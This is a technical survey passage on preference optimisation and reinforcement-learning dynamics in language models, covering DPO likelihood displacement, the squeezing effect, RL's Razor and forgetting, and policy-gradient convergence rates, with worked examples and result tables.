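| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah; variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
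| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; variants of Sure |

When the chosen and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the displacement was harmless because probability moved to variants of the chosen answer that differ only in capitals or a leading space. When the two answers had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning gained probability. Razin and colleagues explain this with the vectors that a network uses to turn its internal state into a logit for each word. DPO moves the internal state along the difference between the chosen and rejected words' vectors. For similar words, most of the shared meaning cancels in that difference, and what remains may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

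### A score that predicts displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes from the text so far in order to predict the next token. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors over all the tokens of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

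H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The score is the expression for the change in the chosen response's probability, with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients, so a higher score predicts a larger fall. The derivation assumes that training can change each embedding freely. It also replaces a set of coefficients with 1, and these coefficients were mostly positive in the models checked.

They tested the score on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B by training each model on groups of 512 comparisons from different parts of the score's range. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores, in exactly the predicted order for every model. In the lowest-scoring groups, it rose. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses nor a comparison of their final embeddings predicted this displacement. Part of the score's success may come from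 length, though. Almost all the dot products between embeddings are positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score, and high-scoring comparisons often had longer rejected responses.

The most serious case came from an attempt to make models refuse more unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the time, and sampled two responses from each model to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model identified refusals, which were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these comparisons cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop, because the objective did not reward helpfulness.

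For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such a comparison, like the choice between "No" and "Never", contains no information about whether to refuse. Comparisons between two non-refusals did the same damage when Razin and colleagues trained on them alone. Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. DPO on a separate set of responses, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, caused no displacement.

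### Pushing down an unlikely response

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) give an account of where the lost probability goes by considering the downward push alone. Suppose again that every response has its own logit. A gradient step that makes one response less likely lowers its logit and raises each other response's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of the other responses gains the most.

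In the running example, responses A, B and C start with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pushing down C changes their log-probabilities in the proportions +0.24, −0.06 and −1.26. B falls even though it wasn't rejected, because A's logit rises by more than B's. Pushing down an unlikely response like C therefore concentrates probability on the most likely one, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Pushing down the most likely response, A, spreads probability to the others instead, with log-probability changes in the proportions −0.26, +0.44 and +0.24.

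In a full DPO step between two one-token answers with separate logits, the upward push on the chosen answer exactly cancels these side effects. The cancellation may not hold for longer responses. After the first token where they differ, the model is continuing two different texts, so the upward and downward pushes act on different predictions.

Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons and tracked many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both became less likely. Ren and Sutherland also summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model was assigning much more probability to its most likely tokens, which need not form a good response.

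Ren and Sutherland also tested whether other responses were losing probability because the rejected responses were already unlikely. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and rejected responses, so that DPO would no longer push down improbable ones. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with an ordinarily trained one, as expected after training on worse responses. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

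DPO can make a model's most likely response even more likely, even when the chosen responses also become more likely. Jian and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to compute 11 × 12 and built comparisons from five correct and five incorrect responses, leaving out the model's most likely response. DPO raised the probabilities of the correct responses and lowered those of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted response.

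*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also reports squeezing in models that take images as well as text, and traces it to rejected responses that already have low probability under the model. *SPS* (2026) argues that a similar concentration of probability narrows the range of solutions a model generates during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

### Protecting the chosen response

The simplest remedy is to add a supervised term to the DPO loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen response. In the refusal experiment this prevented the fall, although filtering the data raised refusals more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the probabilities of chosen responses hardly fell in DPO runs with such a term, but it did not repeat those runs without the term. The term also changes the objective, so the new optimum is generally not π*.

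Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, the optimum lowers every compared response to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Displacement is therefore compatible with the loss, but this does not show that training will cause it, since the DPO loss can have many minimisers and, as Pipano and colleagues accept, their theory leaves out the training process.

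SquaredPO uses a penalty that is smallest when a response keeps its reference probability. If t is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the new loss has (log t)/t wherever DPO has log t. Dividing by t makes any fall in probability count for much more. At β = 0.01, DPO needs a margin of 460 to reach a loss of 0.01. SquaredPO reaches the same loss if the chosen response keeps its reference probability and the rejected one falls to a hundredth of its own.

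In the summarisation experiment, the probabilities of the chosen responses still fell under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. DPO's win rate against the untrained model was 52% after one pass through the data, 45% after two and 35% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed at 51%. SquaredPO did not get worse with longer training, but it hardly improved on the untrained model at any point. Pipano and colleagues had not tuned its settings.

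Chen and colleagues work out when a gradient step protects the chosen response. Suppose the loss gives the upward push a weight of d_w and the downward push a weight of d_l, and let ρ be the cosine between s_w and s_l, assumed positive. The chosen response does not fall, and the rejected one does not rise, when

ρ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ ‖s_l‖/(ρ‖s_w‖).

They call this range the disentanglement band. The probabilities of both responses fall when the ratio is below the band and rise when it is above. In the earlier example, with lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine ρ of 0.8, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO always weights the two pushes equally, so its ratio is 1, which is below the band, and both probabilities fall. As ρ approaches 1, the band shrinks to a single point, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that similar responses cause the most trouble.

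Their correction, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes so that the ratio becomes ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, this multiplies the upward push by 1.41 and the downward push by 0.71. The chosen response then changes by +0.28 and the rejected one by −0.57, but the margin grows less than half as fast. The guarantee covers only one comparison and a very small step of plain gradient descent, so other comparisons in the same batch could still lower the chosen response's probability.

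Calibrating each comparison separately would not change the optimum. The correction multiplies C's gradient by the same factor whether C beats A or loses to it, so updates that cancel at π* still cancel. In practice, Chen and colleagues reduce noise by using running averages over many comparisons. Every winning response then gets one factor and every losing response another, so the updates to C no longer cancel exactly.

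They tested the correction with AdamW on four models. The largest gain for DPO was on Mistral-7B, where the average score on six benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncorrected model scored 23% on ARC, a four-option science test where guessing would give 25%, so the correction was improving on a run that had failed. On Qwen2.5-7B the average rose from 44.8 to 45.3. The standard error of that average is about 0.8 if errors on the six benchmarks are independent, so the gain could be due to chance. Pythia-2.8B gained about two points on four benchmarks, and the corrected model won 71% of conversational comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Results mostly changed little for losses that already protected the chosen response. The correction seems most useful when training without it goes badly.

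Some reports of displacement describe a milder problem. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, DPO's implicit reward for chosen responses rose early in training and then fell to about +2, while the reward for rejected ones fell to −25. A positive implicit reward means the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model. They had lost only part of an earlier gain, so this was not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

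### When a fall is harmless or useful

In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that displacement can be a sign that DPO is learning the information in the data. They rescale the ratio π*/π_ref to sum to one over all responses, which makes it a probability distribution. Learning this distribution sharpens the policy if the distribution is concentrated on a few responses, and flattens the policy if it is spread over many. When the policy flattens, responses that were likely under the reference model lose probability to a wide range of alternatives.

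They also describe a dataset for which DPO's minimiser is exactly π*. The chosen responses come from the reference model, and the rejected ones from a distribution proportional to π_ref(π_ref/π*)^β. In the running example at β = 1, the rejected responses would be A 83% of the time, B 15% and C 2%. In a run that reached the optimum, the log-probability of the chosen responses would fall by 0.27 on average, as calculated earlier, so preventing that fall would keep the policy from reaching π*.

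Won and colleagues report that learning from real instruction-following datasets usually requires flattening the policy, and that learning from such data is associated with better general instruction-following. More concentrated information helped with factual questions. The flattening is close to the opposite of Ren and Sutherland's account, in which DPO makes the policy more concentrated. The probabilities of the chosen responses should fall under both accounts, so deciding between them also requires measuring how spread out the policy has become and how good the responses are that gained probability.

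Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has improved many models in that setting. Lowering the probability of rejected responses may even be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this from raising the probability of chosen responses, and finds that it had no clear effect on behaviour close to the training data but shaped behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than imitating the chosen responses does. Displacement is less likely to be harmless in mathematics, because few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made mathematics and reasoning worse.

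### Where the compared responses come from

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often in the data than the policy's implicit reward predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. The proof assumes that each response's log-probability can move independently of the others. Under that assumption, a response that has won every comparison should always become more likely. In their experiments, one step on a single comparison raised the probability of the chosen response and of a response with a similar meaning, but one step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many chosen responses. They attribute these drops to overlap in meaning between responses, which lets one comparison's update undo another's.

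The squeezing effect gives a reason to compare responses that the current policy is likely to produce. In a fixed dataset written by people or other models, the rejected response is often one the policy would almost never give, and lowering its probability raises that of the policy's most likely response. A response sampled from the policy is more likely to be that most likely response. However, Razin and colleagues sampled the responses in their refusal experiment from the models they then trained, and displacement was still severe. Sampling both responses from one model avoids improbable rejected responses, but it can also make the two responses very similar. Razin and colleagues also sampled only once, so the samples no longer came from the current policy once training had changed it.

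Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Kim and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from the model, as judged by a reward model, and trained with DPO. They then repeated the process with samples from the trained model. The model from the first round won 53% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on the original data, and the model from the second round won 59%. The new responses were both better and closer to what the model would write itself, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributed to the gain.

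## Why on-policy reinforcement learning stays near its starting model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate a fixed set of responses, often written by people or by another model. On-policy reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own responses, sampled afresh as the policy changes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, because of this difference, on-policy training reaches the policy closest in KL divergence to the starting model, out of the many that solve a new task equally well. They use this to explain why reinforcement learning causes less catastrophic forgetting, the loss of a model's earlier abilities, than SFT does.

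The claim matters most when the objective has no KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* reports that recent training recipes for tool-using models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it. Without the penalty, if a response earns 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing, every policy that always passes is optimal. Suppose B and C are both correct in the running example and A is wrong. Always answering B, always answering C and every mixture of the two earn the maximum reward of 1, so the training process determines which of these policies the model reaches.

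### The rejection-sampling lemma and the theorem

Rejection sampling means drawing responses from a distribution p and throwing away the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that what remains follows the distribution closest to p among all those that never give a wrong answer. Let S be the set of correct responses and p(S) their total probability. For any distribution q that gives only correct responses,

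KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|S)) − log p(S),

where p(·|S) is p restricted to the correct responses and rescaled to sum to one. The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q = p(·|S). In the example p(S) = 0.4, so filtering the reference model gives (0, 0.75, 0.25), at a divergence of −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92 from the start. Always answering B has a divergence of 1.20, and always answering C has one of 2.30.

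To connect the lemma to training, Shenfeld and colleagues describe policy-gradient learning as two alternating projections. The first filters the current policy's responses to give a distribution q. The second fits the policy to q by minimising KL(q‖π) over the policies the model can represent. By their theorem, repeating these steps leads to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among the representable policies that are always correct, where π₀ is the starting policy.

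The detailed version of the theorem requires that the reward be 0 or 1, that some representable policy always be correct, and that the policies form an exponential family, which roughly means that their logits are linear in the adjustable parameters. Each fitting step must also be exact, or the errors must have a finite sum over the whole run. The theorem also assumes that every policy in the family gives every response nonzero probability. Taken literally, this rules out a policy that is always correct, so the family must also include the limits of its policies. Shenfeld and colleagues accept that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, and offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency in real algorithms.

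When the policy has one free logit per response, the exact procedure needs only one round. Filtering gives the distribution (0, 0.75, 0.25), which the policy can match arbitrarily closely, and further rounds change nothing.

### Plain gradient ascent reaches a different policy

A training run takes a small gradient step before it samples again, rather than fitting the policy exactly to the filtered responses. The calculation below, which is not from Shenfeld and colleagues' paper, follows those steps in the running example, using the average update with no sampling noise.

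As in the earlier gradient example, but now without a KL penalty, each logit θᵢ changes at the rate πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) analyses the same update. Here r̄ = 1 − π_A, so

dθ_A/dt = −π_A(π_B + π_C)

dθ_B/dt = π_A π_B

dθ_C/dt = π_A π_C.

The three rates add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. Dividing the second rate by the third gives

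dθ_B/dθ_C = π_B/π_C = exp(θ_B)/exp(θ_C).

Moving each logit to its own side gives exp(−θ_B) dθ_B = exp(−θ_C) dθ_C, and integrating both sides shows that

1/exp(θ_C) − 1/exp(θ_B)

is also constant. If the starting logits are the logarithms of the starting probabilities, the constant is 1/0.1 − 1/0.3 ≈ 6.67. So 1/exp(θ_C) always stays above 6.67, and exp(θ_C), which starts at 0.1, can never exceed 0.15. Since the sum of the logits is fixed, A's probability can vanish only if θ_B grows without limit. The policy therefore tends to B alone.

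| Average reward | Gradient ascent: A, B, C | KL-closest policy with that reward: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (start) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.68, 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.01, 0.95, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.74, 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.001, 0.986, 0.013 | 0.001, 0.749, 0.250 |
| 1 (limit) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |

C's probability rises to about 0.125 and then falls, although C is always correct. It falls gradually because, late in training, it is roughly proportional to the square root of A's probability. For C's remaining probability to halve, the policy's failure rate has to fall by a factor of four.

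The natural policy gradient, a different update rule, does reach the KL-closest policy. It corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the distribution. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes the update, which multiplies each probability by exp(ηQ) and rescales, where η is the step size and Q the expected reward. B and C get the same factor, so B stays three times as likely as C, and the policy tends to (0, 0.75, 0.25). Both rules learn from the policy's own responses, with the same reward and starting policy, so on-policy sampling alone does not select the KL-closest solution.

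The condition on fitting errors fails here, and the limits of a neural network are not the cause, since three free logits do form an exponential family. After each gradient step, the fitting error is at least the probability still on A. At a learning rate of 1, that probability eventually shrinks like 1/(2t) after t steps, so the sum of the errors grows without limit. Even a finite sum would not be enough. Suppose a run follows the gradient to (0.01, 0.95, 0.04) and then makes every fitting step exact. Its total error is finite, but it converges to (0, 0.96, 0.04), because exact steps preserve the ratio of B to C at which they start. The part of the theorem that allows for inexact steps is therefore wrong as stated. For free logits, the theorem establishes a result about exact reweighting, not about the gradient steps that training takes.

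A weaker form of the claim still holds. A model that always answers B is further from the start than necessary, with a divergence of 1.20 instead of 0.92. But it is much nearer than a model that always answers C, at 2.30, which is what SFT would produce if every demonstration were C. The excess can be larger when there are more correct responses. If a thousand correct responses are almost equally likely at the start, putting all the probability on one of them adds about log 1000 ≈ 6.9 to the smallest possible divergence.

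Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a matching result, that the expected log-ratio between any two correct responses grows at each step in proportion to the difference in their probabilities. In the example it grows at the rate π_A(π_B − π_C). They also simulated a small policy with three correct outputs, and the initially most likely one came to dominate. Real networks share weights between responses and usually train with Adam, so neither calculation predicts which response would dominate in a language model.

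### Forgetting and KL divergence

The experiments in *RL's Razor* test a broader claim than the theorem. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and the robot-control model OpenVLA-7B on picking up a can in simulation. They trained the language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each against the group's average. The reward was pass or fail, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

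Dozens of models were trained with different settings to compare the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and keeping earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss of earlier abilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar accuracy only by losing some of them, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in earlier abilities.

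To look for the cause, researchers built a task small enough to train to convergence. A three-layer network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, any even digit is correct. They first trained the network on this task together with recognising clothes, then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes it lost. One version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another spread the labels over two digits for each parity.

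Forgetting followed the same curve against KL(π₀‖π), measured on the parity task, for reinforcement learning and both kinds of SFT. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). R² was 0.93 for KL(π‖π₀), 0.80 for total variation distance, and between 0.34 and 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the fit with KL(π₀‖π) was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

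The theorem uses KL(π‖π₀), the opposite order, but for any given success rate the same policy is closest to π₀ under both orders. That policy keeps the starting model's proportions among the correct responses and among the wrong ones. The two orders can still give different distances for other policies.

To test whether the divergence determines forgetting or only correlates with it, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the divergence directly. For each image, they computed the always-correct label distribution closest to the pretrained network's and trained with SFT on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did, which supports the link between divergence and forgetting. The result also fits the calculation above, because the oracle labels would have improved little on reinforcement learning if it had already reached the closest policy. SFT on responses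 from a model that had finished reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. A model can therefore get much of the benefit from fixed data, provided the data come from a suitable distribution.

### On-policy data or negative examples

Unlike SFT, GRPO samples from the current policy and lowers the probability of wrong responses. Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these two differences.

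| | Learns only from correct responses | Also pushes wrong responses down |
|---|---|---|
| **Current policy's responses** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| **Fixed responses from other models** | SFT | SimPO |

Both on-policy methods matched the accuracy of the offline ones while diverging much less from the starting model. SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model, had a trade-off similar to that of SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the smaller divergence comes from on-policy data, not from negative examples.

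The offline half of the comparison is more informative because the agreement between 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO was largely predictable. In policy-gradient learning, subtracting the average reward from every score does not change the expected update, so the two methods should move in nearly the same direction on average for any one prompt. The design has a confound, however, since the fixed responses were both old and written by a different model.

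Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, separate these two. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), and measured the average drop on the tasks each model had not trained on. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points. REINFORCE is a simpler policy-gradient method without GRPO's comparison to a group average.

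| | IFEval gain | Drop elsewhere | Countdown gain | Drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a larger model's responses | 25.2 | 27.8 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

On Countdown, GRPO learned more than SFT and forgot nothing, so learning less cannot explain its advantage there. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

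Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on the starting model's own correct responses, which they call Self-SFT. This is rejection sampling from π₀, so by the lemma its data come from exactly the KL-closest distribution of correct responses. The model still forgot severely, so training on data from this distribution is not enough to prevent forgetting. For Llama-3.2-1B on IFEval, Self-SFT ended at a KL divergence of 52 from the starting model, compared with 2.6 for GRPO.

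The likely explanation is that a finite sample differs from the distribution it was drawn from. Chen and colleagues kept at most five responses per prompt and trained on them for two passes, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for the smaller models. A model that exactly minimises the loss on such a dataset puts all its probability on those few responses, even if the starting model spread its probability over many more. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy, even with more passes through the data. Sampling new responses at the start of each pass worked, with mild or no forgetting. The parity task had only ten possible outputs, so this was much less of a problem for oracle SFT.

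### A second account of why it works

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises KL(π*‖π), which heavily penalises a policy for missing anything that the target produces. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖π*), which penalises such omissions only lightly. One might therefore expect SFT to preserve old abilities and reinforcement learning to lose them.

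They tested the expectation that reinforcement learning would forget more than SFT, using one bell curve to represent old knowledge and another to represent the new task. The expectation held when the policy was a single bell curve. Gaining 0.9 of overlap with the new curve reduced overlap with the old one by 0.64 under SFT's objective and by 0.70 under reinforcement learning's. The order reversed when the policy had two bell curves, which they consider more like a language model. Reinforcement learning's objective moved the policy's second curve onto the new task and left the first almost unchanged, while SFT's moved probability away from the first curve and reduced overlap with old knowledge by 0.12.

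That comparison used a learning rate of 0.15 for SFT's objective and 0.01 for reinforcement learning's, because SFT's objective failed to learn the new task at 0.01. When Chen and colleagues placed the new task further away, reinforcement learning began to forget as well. So this account predicts that reinforcement learning forgets less only if the policy already puts some probability near the new behaviour. When correct responses are very rare, on-policy training also has trouble learning at all.

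They doubt that KL divergence predicts forgetting as well as Shenfeld and colleagues found. The correlation was 0.52 across all their tasks, methods and two small models. Typical divergences differ by a factor of ten or more between tasks, so pooling the tasks could hide a closer relation within each one. But even within a task, a higher divergence sometimes comes with less forgetting. On MMLU, Qwen-2.5-1.5B dropped 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 under Self-SFT, and 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2 under ordinary SFT.

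### Replications and objections from 2026

Other groups have reproduced the basic ranking. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B furthest from its starting policy and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO stayed close. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same tendency with one clear exception, an SFT model that beat the reinforcement-learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. That SFT model was trained on demonstrations from a Qwen model, and a Gemma model trained on the same demonstrations forgot across more areas than a Qwen model did. SFT therefore seems to cause less forgetting when the demonstrations are closer to what the model would have written.

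The most direct challenge to the on-policy explanation concerns the learning rate. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to match the next-token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. They varied whether the student or the teacher generated the responses and kept everything else the same. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of which model generated the responses. With KL(teacher‖student) as the loss, accuracy on the new task was almost as high at the lower rate.

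This is good evidence that sampling from the current policy does not by itself protect old abilities. It is weaker evidence about RL's Razor, because imitating a teacher is a different problem. Many policies are optimal under a pass-or-fail reward, so the training method can affect which one is reached, but a student trained to match its teacher's probabilities has one target whichever responses it trains on. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes a similar point about self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information. On-policy sampling determines where the model gets feedback, but the teacher determines what it learns, which need not be the KL-closest solution. The teachers in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments also came from the students' own model family, so their responses were probably closer to the students' own than those in the earlier SFT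 comparisons were.

Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget a great deal over a sequence of tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, on five recent tasks in turn. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 59% when measured just after training on each task to 48% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell further, from 63% to 40%.

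Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence on the new task is the wrong quantity to control. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

B√(HD/2),

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum response length in tokens, and D the average KL divergence per token on the old task's own prompts and responses. Divergence on the new task can stand in for D only if the tasks are similar. A KL penalty measured on the current task slowed learning in their runs without reliably reducing forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the new task because nobody can list everything a pretrained model knows how to do, so their measure is more practical but comes with no such guarantee.

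Two smaller studies found cases where distance did not predict forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the reinforcement-learning model kept more of its earlier ability than the SFT model despite its larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different distance and found nearly identical drift in two models that retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. These results make it hard to treat the parity-task curve as a general law, although divergence may still be a useful warning measure within one task and model.

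On-policy training may itself cause some forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the above-average responses from GRPO runs and trained fresh copies of the starting model to imitate them, with one pass through the same data in either its original order or a shuffled order. For each prompt, they measured how far the final success rate had fallen from its best earlier value. The average fall was larger with the original order in all six combinations of model and task. For a Llama model on programming, it was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. In five of the six combinations, the model trained in the original order also solved fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each.

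As the policy changes, it stops producing some of its earlier solutions, so training no longer reinforces them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes the same weakness in theory. Even when the update formula is correct, a batch sampled from the current policy may contain no examples of a rare old behaviour. In all six of Shen and colleagues' imitation experiments, mixing in earlier successes reduced forgetting, even though such a mixture is less on-policy than standard reinforcement learning.

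## Where policy-gradient training stalls or settles elsewhere

A policy gets no feedback on responses it never samples, so it learns good responses slowly when they start out rare. A run can use all its training steps and still be far from the optimum, even if its gradients are exact. Other runs converge to the wrong policy because several common implementations follow the gradient of a different objective from the stated one.

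### Waiting for a rare response

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. Each has its own logit, there is no KL penalty, and training follows the exact gradient. If the right response has probability p, the average reward is also p, so the right response has an advantage of 1 − p and the wrong one an advantage of −p. As before, each logit changes at a rate equal to its response's probability times its advantage. The two rates are p(1 − p) and −p(1 − p), so the gap between the logits grows at the rate 2p(1 − p). A small change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

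dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

Integrating from a starting probability p₀ gives the time needed to reach one half:

t = ½(1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀)) + log((1 − p₀)/p₀).

When p₀ is small, this is roughly 1/(2p₀), so a response that starts one-tenth as likely takes about ten times as long to learn. The table compares policy-gradient training with supervised imitation of the right response, where the logit gap grows at rate 2(1 − p).

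| Starting probability | Time to reach one half, policy gradient | Time to reach one half, imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |

Policy-gradient training is slow when p, the probability that the policy samples the right response, is small. The policy rarely samples that response, and changing the logit of an unlikely response barely changes its probability. Imitation has only the second problem. Policy-gradient training is also slow when p is near 1. Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the equation unchanged, so going from 0.5 to 0.999 takes another 506 units.

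A KL penalty does not speed up training, because its gradient is zero at the reference model and afterwards pulls the policy back toward that model. If the reference model gives the right response a probability of 0.001 and β = 0.1, the probability at the optimum is 0.96, but training takes more than 506 units of time to reach 0.5.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that with exact gradients and one logit per response, the average reward converges to its maximum, even though the objective is not concave in the logits. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, the shortfall in reward after t steps is at most

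1/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in the run. The shortfall also eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ here is the reward gap between the best response and the second best, so no better analysis could improve on the 1/t rate.

The guarantee is weak because c can be tiny. If training starts with K equally likely responses, the bound becomes 5K²/t, which is useless when K is as large as the number of responses a language model can give. The best response can even become less likely at first. The paper gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. Starting from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it took more than 7,000 steps to escape from the second-best response. In the second case, the logit of the second-best response initially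 grows more than four times as fast as that of the best one. Once the second-best response dominates, the average reward is near 0.9, so the best response has an advantage of only about 0.1.

The wait can be far longer when a task requires a sequence of decisions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a task with at most three actions in each state. Even with exact gradients and a policy that starts out uniform, the number of steps needed to come within 0.07 of the best average value is at least

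(c₁/η)|S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))),

where η is the learning rate, |S| the number of states, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The key states form a chain. Each takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it. Ignoring constant factors, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the later ones take 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

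Earlier work had proved that the same method always reaches the optimum eventually. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) presents both results and gives the same intuition for the delay as the two-response example, that progress is slow when the best action has a probability close to zero. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a hard task, and nobody has shown that language-model tasks share its structure. But their theorem shows that exact gradients and a uniform start do not guarantee that training will finish in a reasonable time.

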